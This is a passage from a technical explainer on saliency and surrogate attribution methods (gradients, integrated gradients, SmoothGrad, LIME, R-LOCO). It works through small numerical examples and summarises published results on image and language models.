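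*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output changes if the input goes to zero. The estimate can be poor over such a long step. Setting pixel 1 to zero lowers the cat score by 4, but gradient × input predicts a drop of 6.

Gradient × input also depends on which brightness is coded as 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is 0, the product can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), two networks classify the same digits with identical results, but one receives brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other on a scale from −1 to 0. Their gradients are the same, but their gradient × input maps differ. Maps made with the product look sharper, but some of the sharpness comes from the photograph, because an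 edge in the image can appear in the product even if the gradient has no edge there.

### Before or after the softmax

Most classifiers turn their class scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = e^(S_c) / (e^(S₁) + e^(S₂) + … + e^(S_n))

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class score S_c rather than the probability computed from it. A class's probability can rise simply because the scores of the other classes fall, and they wanted to concentrate on the class itself. They give this reason when describing a companion method that generates a typical image of a class.

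To see the difference, give the small network a second class, "dog", with the score h₁ + h₂. For the example image this is 3, with the gradient (2, 0, 2). The probability of "cat" is then 0.73. When there are only two classes, its gradient is

p_cat · p_dog · (gradient of the cat score − gradient of the dog score)

which comes to 0.197 · (1, −1, 2), or about (0.20, −0.20, 0.39). On the cat score, pixel 1 had three times the weight of pixel 2. On the probability the two are equally strong, because brightening pixel 1 raises the dog score nearly as fast as the cat score.

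Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turned this into a general objection. Adding any function g(x) of the input to every class score changes each exponential in the softmax to e^(S + g) = e^g · e^S. The factor e^g appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The new network gives the same probabilities as the old one for every input, but the gradient of every class score now includes the gradient of g, which can be chosen to produce any saliency map.

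For the small network, adding 10x₂ − 4x₃ to both scores is enough to turn the darkest pixel of the map into the brightest and to black out the one that was brightest:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness in the image | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient of the cat score | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Saliency map (absolute values) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient of the cat probability | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.39 |
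| Gradient of the cat score after the addition | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Gradient of the cat probability after the addition | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.39 |

The score gradients of ordinary networks often outline the object, even though score gradients can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that this happens because a class score also reflects how typical an image is of its class, although nobody trained the network for this. The gradient would then point towards a more typical image. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that made its scores reflect typicality more, another had a term that made them reflect it less, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy remained. By this measure, the first and third versions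 had the best maps and the second had the worst.

A further test used all the maps to pick unimportant pixels for the standard network. Maps from the first and third versions identified these pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. This result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a network's score gradients mainly describe how that network decides.

The softmax argument proves that a misleading g can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the same theoretical point, that two training runs could end in models with identical outputs and very different score gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) even reports better localisation in images with scores than with probabilities, though the results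 of plain gradient methods fluctuated a lot between the two.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid score gradients. It seems enough to avoid them when explaining why the network chose one class over another. A map of the cat score may still show what the network associates with cats. To explain why the network scored "cat" above "dog", the user can differentiate the difference between the two scores, or the logarithm of the probability, because g cancels in both. The score difference also avoids a practical problem with probabilities, whose gradients shrink almost to zero when the network is very confident.

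These choices remove only the ambiguity that comes from the softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, rapid oscillation to any output can distort its gradient. For example, adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) never changes an output by more than 0.001 but can change its derivative by up to 10.

### Saturation

A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. The S-shaped flu model gave its highest scores at high temperatures, where its curve was nearly flat. With two features, the problem already appears in a very simple function:

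f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

The score, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At (0, 0) the score is 0. At (1, 1) the expression inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the score is 1. Both gradients are zero at (1, 1), so the saliency map and gradient × input are zero for both features, even though only these features could have raised the score from 0 to 1.

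*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network with this behaviour to show that removing one feature at a time also fails. Either feature alone keeps the score at 1, so removing only one does not change it.

Gradient × input can jump suddenly even when the score barely changes. For the function max(0, x − 10), it is 0 when x is just below 10 but slightly more than 10 when x is just above 10, where the function's output is still close to 0.

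### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. Their method, integrated gradients, moves along the straight line between the two, averages each feature's gradient over that line and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

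In the example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). While α is below 0.5, the features sum to less than 1 and both gradients are 1. Above 0.5, both are 0. The average gradient is therefore 0.5 for each feature. Each feature changes by 1 along the line, so its attribution is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The two shares add up to 1, the rise in the score. The shares always add up to the change in the score, a property called completeness. As α increases, the score changes at the rate Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and the integral of each term is one feature's share. The method also removes the jump at 10, because with a baseline of 0, x's share is max(0, x − 10), which grows continuously.

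Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total every time. With only five points in the example (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), each feature gets 0.4. The total is 0.8 instead of 1, so the user needs to add more points.

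Integrated gradients divides the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score among the features, so its results depend on the baseline as much as on the input. If the baseline is (0, 1), the score is already 1 there and both features receive zero. The method is no longer a linear approximation at one point, so the shares of 0.5 do not predict how the score responds near (1, 1), where small changes have no effect.

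Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline with a score near zero and no recognisable content, such as a black image. But with a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero wherever the image is black, so the black ball disappears again. A baseline can also be a second real input, which the section on comparisons covers.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line used by integrated gradients is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with identical roles and values. When the inputs to min(x₁, x₂) change from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while SHAP's averaging over feature orders gives each feature half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

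The results can still help find faults in a model. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they need, integrated gradients showed that the network treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry model, several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, and Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the network's design.

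Other methods get similar numbers with less computation. Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, compares every unit in the network with its value on a reference input and needs only one backward pass. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, its drawback is that it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth instead change the network by removing the constant from every layer. In a ReLU network without constants, doubling the input doubles every hidden value, so the same units stay on along the line from zero to the input. The gradient is constant along that line, so gradient × input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

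### SmoothGrad

Raw saliency maps of photographs are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over regions that look irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative itself fluctuates. They changed an image's pixel values slightly in a random direction. The change was too small to see and the network's answer stayed correct, but the derivatives for a single pixel still changed considerably.

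Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the gradients M:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise), with noise from N(0, σ²)

The SmoothGrad paper recommends noise with a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore takes about 50 backward passes instead of one. Like LIME, it describes the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input, and the next section shows when the two methods agree.

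The evidence for SmoothGrad in the 2017 paper is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of plain or integrated gradients, but they had no independent record of which pixels the network used. A more coherent map could just match people's expectations better.

Averaging also does not fix saturation unless the noise moves enough copies onto the sloping part of the function. In the two-feature example at (1, 1), noise with σ = 0.2 brings the sum of the features below 1 in about 2 of every 10,000 copies, so the average gradient is still practically zero.

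### From word vectors to words

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that often has thousands of entries. The gradient for each token has the same number of entries, which must be reduced to a single score. Suppose a token has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (1, 2). Adding up the absolute values of the gradient gives 3, and its Euclidean length is about 2.24. Gradient × input, summed over the entries, gives 2·1 + (−1)·2 = 0, so the token looks important by the first two measures but irrelevant by the third.

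*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the sum of absolute values as a baseline and adds the results over all tokens in a source. Because no token can lower this total, longer sources tend to score higher. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests gradient × input on token embeddings.

Neither measure is easy to interpret in terms of words. A pixel can get slightly brighter, but a small change to the embedding of "bad" does not produce a slightly different word. The zero vector does not correspond to a word either, but Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for text, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes baselines filled with the embeddings of special mask or padding tokens, which at least appear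 in training.

For a language model, the number to explain can be the raw score or log-probability of one token, as in the methods that *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reviews, or the log-probability of a whole answer. The softmax argument is a reason to prefer log-probabilities to raw token scores here too, because a language model chooses its next token through a softmax.

### Results on language models

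Computing gradients requires access to a model's internals, so the published tests use open models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The results range from excellent to worse than guessing.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven such models on four English tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, deleted the rest and measured how much of the prediction remained. They then did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so an uninformative explanation should score about 50%.

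Gradients achieved the study's best result, a win rate of 97.2% for Llama 3.1 8B on e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. On short film reviews, the same model's gradients reached only 46.0%. Across all models and tasks, 18 of 56 combinations using gradients or attention weights fell below 50%, and most of these involved gradients. Some were so close to 50% that chance could explain the shortfall. In the clear failures, the gradient highlighted function words near the start of the sentence, such as "a", rather than "gorgeous".

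The wording of the prompt mattered too. For GPT-2 on e-SNLI, three phrasings of the same task gave gradient win rates of 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6%.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared gradients with LIME on BERT, an older and smaller language model. They measured how much of the prediction remained when they kept only the top-ranked tokens. LIME did better on short reviews (0.62 against 0.39), but the gradient did better on long ones (0.52 against 0.18), possibly because LIME has to estimate many more weights for a long text.

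Deleting most of a text produces inputs unlike the model's training data, so a low win rate may be partly due to the test itself. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the deleted text with tokens from other examples, the best result fell only slightly, to 90.1%.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used a gentler test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They blanked out token embeddings at random, with probabilities that depended on the attributions. Earlier scores of this kind had rewarded methods for keeping more of the text, so Huang and Chan had every method keep the same expected number of tokens.

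In the test that favoured keeping important tokens, plain gradients averaged 0.50 against 0.43 for random attributions on one model, and 0.47 against 0.37 on the other. In the test that favoured removing them, plain gradients scored higher than random attributions on one model (0.88 against 0.78) but about the same on the other (0.49 against 0.50). Integrated gradients did about as well as plain gradients in both tests.

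*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found a much larger benefit from integrated gradients. Its score combines a test that masks the highest-ranked tokens with one that recovers them, and higher is better. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Known 1000 (factual prompts) | SQuAD v2.0 (questions about a passage) | IMDb (film reviews) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
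| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |

Gradient × input is clearly better than random only on SQuAD, where the answer is usually a few words of the passage. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to find the tokens for steering a model's behaviour, also got more reliable results from integrated gradients than from plain gradients or SmoothGrad. The disagreement with Huang and Chan suggests that the ranking of methods depends on the test, so a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence that a method will work well for another use.

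Methods designed for language models can do better still. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tested methods on 60 cases where a model had produced a wrong token, masking the input tokens each method ranked highest until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network using special rules for each type of layer, succeeded in every case with about two tokens masked on average. The plain gradient failed in some cases, and its weights were more spread out.

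In an example from Huang and Chan, a negative film review contains the phrase "very little positive", which supports the negative prediction only as a whole. Gradient methods tended to highlight "positive" or a nearby word on its own. Better scaling or smoothing may not fix this failure.

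## What the weights measure, and when the two methods agree

At 38 °C, the S-shaped flu model had a gradient of 0.5 per degree, and a line fitted to five temperatures had a slope of 0.27. If the copies of the input come from a bell curve around it, the fitted slope is exactly the average of the model's gradients over the region that the copies cover. As that region shrinks to a point, the slope approaches the gradient at the input. The LIME package uses bins and masks instead of a bell curve, so its weights measure something slightly different.

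### The fitted slope as an average gradient

Take a model with one numerical feature. Add noise ε to the input x, where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Run the model on many such copies and fit a line, with every copy counting equally. As the number of copies grows, the least-squares slope approaches

slope = Cov(ε, f(x + ε)) / Var(ε) = E[ε · f(x + ε)] / σ²

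where E stands for the average over the noise. Now write φ for the density of the noise. Its derivative is φ′(ε) = −(ε/σ²)·φ(ε), which allows an integration by parts:

E[ε · f(x + ε)] / σ² = −∫ f(x + ε) φ′(ε) dε = ∫ f′(x + ε) φ(ε) dε = E[f′(x + ε)]

The boundary terms vanish because the density falls to zero much faster than any ordinary score grows, and the result is Stein's identity. The identity also holds with many features if each gets its own independent noise, because the features are then uncorrelated across the copies and we can calculate each slope separately.

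SmoothGrad estimates the average on the right, as long as it averages the gradients with their signs. SmoothGrad and a regression on noisy copies therefore have the same expected result. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) cites a 2021 proof by Agarwal and colleagues that LIME without its bins comes close to gradient-based methods. With few copies, SmoothGrad and the regression can still differ a lot, because the regression needs more copies than there are features.

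The derivation assumes that f has no jumps, so it does not apply to decision trees or random forests, whose gradients are zero between jumps. If a tree outputs 0 below 38 °C and 1 above it, SmoothGrad returns zero at any noise level, but a regression centred on 38 °C has a slope of 0.4/σ, or 0.4 per degree if σ is one degree.

LIME also gives more weight to copies nearer x. If the kernel is a Gaussian of width ν centered on x, multiplying it by the Gaussian density of the noise gives a narrower Gaussian, up to a constant factor, with variance σ²ν²/(σ² + ν²). The fitted slope is the average gradient over this narrower Gaussian, so the spread of the copies and the kernel width affect it only through this combined variance.

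The copies may also be centred on the average of the data, μ, instead of on the input. The combined curve is then centred at (ν²μ + σ²x)/(ν² + σ²). When ν equals σ, this point is halfway between the input and μ, and the slope describes the model at μ as much as at the input.

### A function with two correct slopes

The scale can determine even the sign of a weight. Take

f(x) = −x + 0.2·sin(10x)

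at x = 0. This is a falling line with a small, fast wave on top. Its gradient is −1 + 2·cos(10x), which is +1 at x = 0. The average of cos(10ε) over the noise is exp(−50σ²), so the averaged slope is −1 + 2·exp(−50σ²). The table also gives R² for the fitted line.

| Noise σ | Slope | R² of the fitted line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the gradient) | +1.00 | – |
| 0.05 | +0.76 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | +0.21 | 0.15 |
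| 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.73 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.93 |

The local effect of x has a definite value only at a specified scale. Choosing the scale with the best fit does not remove this dependence, because the fit is very good at both 0.05 and 0.5, where the slopes have opposite signs. Both slopes are correct, since raising x from 0 to 0.1 increases the score by 0.07, while raising it from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 1.11.

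Trained models behave this way too. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They then sampled 2,000 points from a circle around one input, fitted a logistic regression to the network's predictions, and repeated this with smaller circles. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in smaller ones. The surrogate became more accurate as the circle shrank, until its accuracy and coefficients stabilized. However, they note that an accurate surrogate for a tiny region is probably not much use, and they recommend fitting surrogates over a range of sizes and showing the user how the coefficients change.

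*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses LIME to explain a random forest's predictions on a German credit dataset with 20 features. Halving LIME's kernel width changed the sign of 20% of the weights.

Averaging has one clear advantage over taking the gradient at a single point, because it limits how much a small change in the scores can alter the slope. The previous section described an oscillation that never changes a score by more than 0.001 but can change its gradient by 10. If the scores of two models never differ by more than δ, the identity implies that their averaged slopes differ by at most 0.8·δ/σ. With σ = 0.1, the oscillation can therefore change the averaged slope by at most 0.008. This limit grows without bound as σ approaches zero.

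How far a gradient can be trusted depends on how quickly it changes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model could be any polynomial, its score and gradient at one input give no information about its values at any finite set of other points, because for every combination of values there is a polynomial that fits. The gradient becomes informative if it can change by at most a known amount, β, per unit of distance. If g is the gradient's size at the input, a step of length λ in its direction raises the score by at least gλ − βλ²/2, which is positive for any step shorter than 2g/β. For the wavy function, g is 1 and β is 20, so the gradient guarantees a higher score for any step shorter than 0.1, though the score stays above its starting value until about 0.19. For a large neural network, users rarely know a useful value of β.

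### LIME's bins and a linear model

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the choice of scale should not matter. It is the easiest possible test for LIME, and the result depends on which version of LIME someone analyses:

| Version of LIME | Weight of a feature in a linear model | Can the kernel width change it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell-curve noise, no bins | The coefficient | No |
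| Simplified tabular version | Coefficient × (feature's average inside the input's bin − average outside it), both measured on the weighted copies | Yes, even to zero |
| Package, tables | Coefficient × (average of the input's bin − average of the other bins) | No |
| Package, images | For each pixel in the patch, coefficient × (pixel − replacement), added up | No |
| Package, text | About 1.36 × coefficient × the word's TF-IDF value | Result checked at the default width |

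The simplified version comes from *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020). It assumes bell-shaped training data and measures distance between the actual feature values, whereas the package counts the features whose bins changed. Garreau and von Luxburg tested it on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight unused features. With a kernel width of 1, the weights on x₁ and x₂ were 11.4 and −4.1, although the coefficients are equal in size. With a width of 0.53, the weight on x₂ disappeared.

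The weight disappears because the centre of the neighbourhood shifts. When the centre is exactly in the middle of the input's bin, the feature has the same average inside the bin as outside it, so the weight is zero. For example, if a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one of its four bins runs from 0 to 0.67. An input of 0.43 and a kernel width of 0.53 put the centre at 0.43/(1 + 0.53²) ≈ 0.34, the midpoint of that bin.

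Garreau and von Luxburg later analysed the package's actual bins and kernel, leaving out only feature selection and the small ridge penalty. In this version the kernel width cannot erase a feature of a linear model, but the number of bins can. Take f(x) = x, with training values spread evenly from −10 to 10:

| Value of x | Gradient | SHAP | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
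| −1 | 1 | −1 | −3.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.33 | 5 |

With five bins, the middle one runs from −2 to 2. The feature averages 0 inside that bin and 0 across the other four, so the weight is zero whatever the coefficient. In an experiment with ten features, going from four bins to five brought every weight in the explanation close to zero.

The table also shows that a LIME weight from the package is not a slope, even when the model is a straight line. The weight is negative for an input of −1 because values in that bin are lower than average, although raising x always raises the score.

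For nonlinear models and a very wide kernel, the package's weights follow the same rule as the equal-weight explanation of "not bad film", except that copies inside the input's bin replace copies that contain the word. Two rows that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, but a small change that crosses the edge of a bin can produce a very different one. On a wine dataset, Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed that LIME gave indistinguishable explanations for different wines in the same bins. If the bins for the wavy function were much wider than one wave (about 0.63), most of the wave would average out inside each bin, and LIME's weight would reflect only the falling trend.

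Narrowing the kernel does not make the explanation more local than its bins. As in the test by Gaudel and colleagues, all the weights go to zero as the kernel width goes to zero, and at intermediate widths some weights in the wine model changed sign. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend a wide kernel. A wide kernel makes the weights steadier, but it also sets a large scale for the explanation, which may not be the scale the user had in mind.

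These formulas describe what LIME approaches as the number of copies grows without limit. The mathematical guarantee is very weak in realistic cases. With ten features and four bins, it applies only beyond 10¹⁶ copies. In experiments on linear models with 10 and 20 features, however, the weights from 5,000 copies, averaged over 100 runs, matched the formula. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* reports a similar match for text with the default settings.

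### Image patches and integrated gradients

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui used the package's coin-flip sampling and default kernel, again without the penalty. Suppose a model adds up the brightness of all the pixels. Under their formula for linear models, replacing patches with their own average colours gives every patch a weight of zero, because the total doesn't change. With a black replacement, each patch's weight is its total brightness.

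For a linear model, the same formula gives the integrated gradients summed over each patch, if the baseline is the replacement image. The two methods also agree when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each patch, even if those functions are nonlinear. LIME only compares each patch with its replacement, so each function contributes two values to the fit. A linear surrogate reproduces both values exactly, and the patch's weight is the difference between them. By completeness, integrated gradients gives each patch the same difference.

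So with the same baseline and enough copies, the two methods can disagree only if the effect of one patch depends on another. They may still agree when there is such an interaction. The saturated function 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) has one, yet equal-weight LIME gives each feature 0.5, just as integrated gradients did. The methods do disagree in the min(x₁, x₂) example, where integrated gradients gave x₁ all the credit and equal-weight LIME splits it evenly.

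Garreau and Mardaoui measured how well the two methods agree on trained networks, using 1,000 images per network. They took the five highest-ranked patches from each method and divided the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. Random lists would score about 0.05.

| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden layer | Small (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.99 |
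| 4 layers | Small | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | Small | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | Large photographs | 0.43 |
| InceptionV3 | Large photographs | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means that the lists share two or three of their five patches. The trend fits the idea that more complex networks have stronger interactions, but the larger networks also received different images with more patches. The methods matched only in their rankings, and the weights themselves often differed considerably. The experiment did not test which method's patches mattered more to the network.

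For a shape detector, LIME's weights depend on how it divides the image into patches. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1. If it is spread over p patches, each gets about 1/2^(p−1) with a wide kernel and a black replacement, because a patch affects the output only when the other p − 1 are all present, which happens in about that share of the copies. If the shape is spread over five patches, each gets a weight of about 0.06, although removing any one of them from the original image would lower the score from 1 to 0.

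### Choosing the neighbourhood first

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats eight explanation methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, as ways of approximating a model with a simpler function. The methods differ in the neighbourhood where the approximation should hold and in the loss, or measure of error, that it should minimise.

The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem. Let G be the set of simple functions allowed as explanations, and let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function in G can achieve over all inputs. Then for any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. The proof uses the line segment from the input being explained to the input where the explanation is furthest from the model as the second neighbourhood. The error at that furthest input is at least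 d by definition.

For the wavy function between −1 and 1, the best straight line is y = −x. Its largest error is 0.2, so d is 0.2. The tangent at 0 is y = x, which is very accurate close to 0 but off by 2.1 at x = 1.

The theorem applies to any model, but it guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists somewhere, and that neighbourhood may consist of inputs that nobody cares about. Still, no explanation from G works for every neighbourhood unless the model itself belongs to G. Users should therefore decide which changes to the input they care about, such as a small nudge to a feature or its removal, before they choose a method.

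### Regional explanations

Distance may be the wrong way to define a neighbourhood if a model follows different rules for different groups of inputs. Amoukou and Brunel tested a model with six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

- if x₆ is zero or less, the score is x₁ + x₂
- if x₆ is above zero, the score is x₃ + x₄

For an input with x₁ = 0.1, x₃ = 0.9 and x₆ = −0.3, the score depends on x₁ and x₂, and small changes to x₃ or x₄ have no effect. But LIME also draws new values of x₆, so about half of its copies follow the other rule. The default kernel hardly corrects for this, because the copies that follow the input's own rule get only 52% of the total kernel weight. The formula for the package's limiting weights gives x₁ a weight of 0.17 and x₃ a weight of 0.48, even though the model doesn't use x₃ for this input.

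The gradient correctly gives x₁ and x₂ a slope of 1 and x₃ and x₄ a slope of 0. But it also gives x₆ a slope of 0, so it does not show that x₆ decides which rule applies. LIME's weight for x₃ makes sense as a description of what might happen if x₆ changed too, but not of how the model scored this input.

In 50 runs of this test, Amoukou and Brunel checked whether each method's two highest-ranked features, excluding x₆, were the two the model was using. Of the features selected this way, 53% were correct for LIME and 41% for SHAP, compared with 40% expected from guessing. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME meets a weaker requirement, which is that a feature the model never uses, such as x₅ here, gets a weight of zero apart from sampling noise.

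Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), groups inputs by which features matter for them:

1. Train one predictor on all the features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For every row of data, record how much the error grows when each feature is missing. This gives the row a list of importances.
3. Group the rows with similar lists.
4. Average the lists within each group, and use the result as the explanation for all its members. A new input gets the explanation of the nearest group.

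R-LOCO identified the right features 97% of the time in the same test. On a harder model with products of features, its score was 67%, compared with 44% for LIME. Amoukou and Brunel prove that if every row in a group follows the same rule, R-LOCO's importances depend only on that rule. Rows that follow another rule distort the result in proportion to their share of the group.

The grouping can fail completely. For example, the score might be x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative. Leaving out either feature then causes the same squared error under both rules, so the rules cannot be told apart from the lists of importances. Recording the sign of the error as well as its size solves this case.

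Amoukou and Brunel also tested R-LOCO on two real datasets by setting the top-ranked features to zero and measuring how much the model's error grew. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the California housing data, it did best for the top three features, but another regional method did slightly better when more features were set to zero. R-LOCO measures increases in error, so its importances do not show whether a feature raised or lowered an applicant's score. It also gives everyone in a group the same list of importances.

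## Why a weighted sum cannot express interactions between features

In the two-rule model at the end of the previous section, neither LIME nor the gradient showed that x₆ decides which rule applies. The features x₁ and x₆ interact, and a weighted sum has no term for an interaction. We can calculate the minimum resulting error exactly.

### The mixed difference

Take two features that can each be on (1) or off (0), and keep all the others fixed. The model then gives four scores, one for each corner of a square. Their mixed difference is

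δ = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

δ is the effect of switching on feature 1 while feature 2 is on, minus the effect while feature 2 is off. If the two effects are equal, δ is zero and the features do not interact.

For a weighted sum g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, the mixed difference is

(w₀ + w₁ + w₂) − (w₀ + w₁) − (w₀ + w₂) + w₀ = 0

Everything cancels, whatever the weights are. So if the model's δ is not zero, no weighted sum can match the model at all four corners. Write e for the model's score minus the surrogate's output at each corner. Subtracting one mixed difference from the other gives

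e(1,1) − e(1,0) − e(0,1) + e(0,0) = δ

At least one of these errors must therefore be |δ|/4 or larger in size. When all four corners count equally, least squares gives errors of +δ/4 at (1,1) and (0,0) and −δ/4 at the other two corners, because equal-sized errors satisfy the equation with the smallest sum of squares. A surrogate with these errors always exists, since any four numbers with a mixed difference of zero come from some weighted sum. In "not bad film", δ was 0.6, which is why the surrogate missed every score by 0.15.

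A kernel weights the corners unequally, so the best fit has larger errors where the weight is smaller. The sizes of the four errors still add up to |δ|, so the kernel can only move error from one corner to another.

### AND and exclusive-or

The table shows how this affects explanations of two simple functions. AND outputs 1 only if both features are on, and exclusive-or outputs 1 if exactly one of them is on. Each surrogate comes from a fit that weights all four combinations of feature values equally.

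| Features 1 and 2 | AND | Surrogate for AND | Exclusive-or | Surrogate for exclusive-or |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mixed difference | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Weight of each feature | – | 0.5 | – | 0 |
| R² | – | 0.67 | – | 0 |

For an AND of two features, each feature gets a weight of 0.5. Removing either feature reduces the score to zero, although a reader would expect from these weights that half of it would remain.

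For exclusive-or, both weights are zero, although the two features determine the score. Feature 1 raises the score by 1 when feature 2 is off and lowers it by 1 when feature 2 is on, so its average effect is zero. If a lending model favoured women in one postcode and men in another by the same amount, a linear explanation could likewise give sex a weight of zero, and an auditor who concluded from this that the model ignores sex would be wrong.

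Narrowing the kernel to a width of 1, with squared distance equal to the number of missing features, changes the surrogate's weights to 0.73 each for AND and −0.46 each for exclusive-or. As in the "not bad film" example, narrowing the kernel further brings each weight close to the drop in score from removing that feature alone, which is 1 for AND and −1 for exclusive-or. The error then concentrates on the copy with both features missing. For exclusive-or, the surrogate's output there approaches 2, while the true score is 0.

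### The gradient of a product

The product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has the gradient (x₂, x₁), which is (0, 0) at the origin. The saliency map there is blank, even though raising both features to 1 raises the score to 1. SmoothGrad does not help, because it averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input, and when the noise has a mean of zero, so do the gradients. A linear model fitted to noisy copies of this input also has slopes of zero, with an R² of zero at every noise level.

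Away from the origin the gradient is no longer zero, but it still does not reveal the interaction. Compare the product with (x₁² + x₂²)/2, which has no interaction, at the input (1, 1):

- Both functions have a score of 1 and a gradient of (1, 1).
- Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each feature 0.5 in both functions.
- So does SHAP, if zero replaces the missing features.
- So does LIME with the same replacement and equal weights.

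Yet setting x₁ to zero lowers the product to 0 and the sum of squares only to 0.5. These methods return the same results for both functions, except for LIME's intercept and measures of fit. LIME's R² is 0.67 for the product and 1 for the sum of squares.

### When more copies or a smaller neighbourhood help

More copies reduce the sampling error in LIME's weights but not the error from an interaction.

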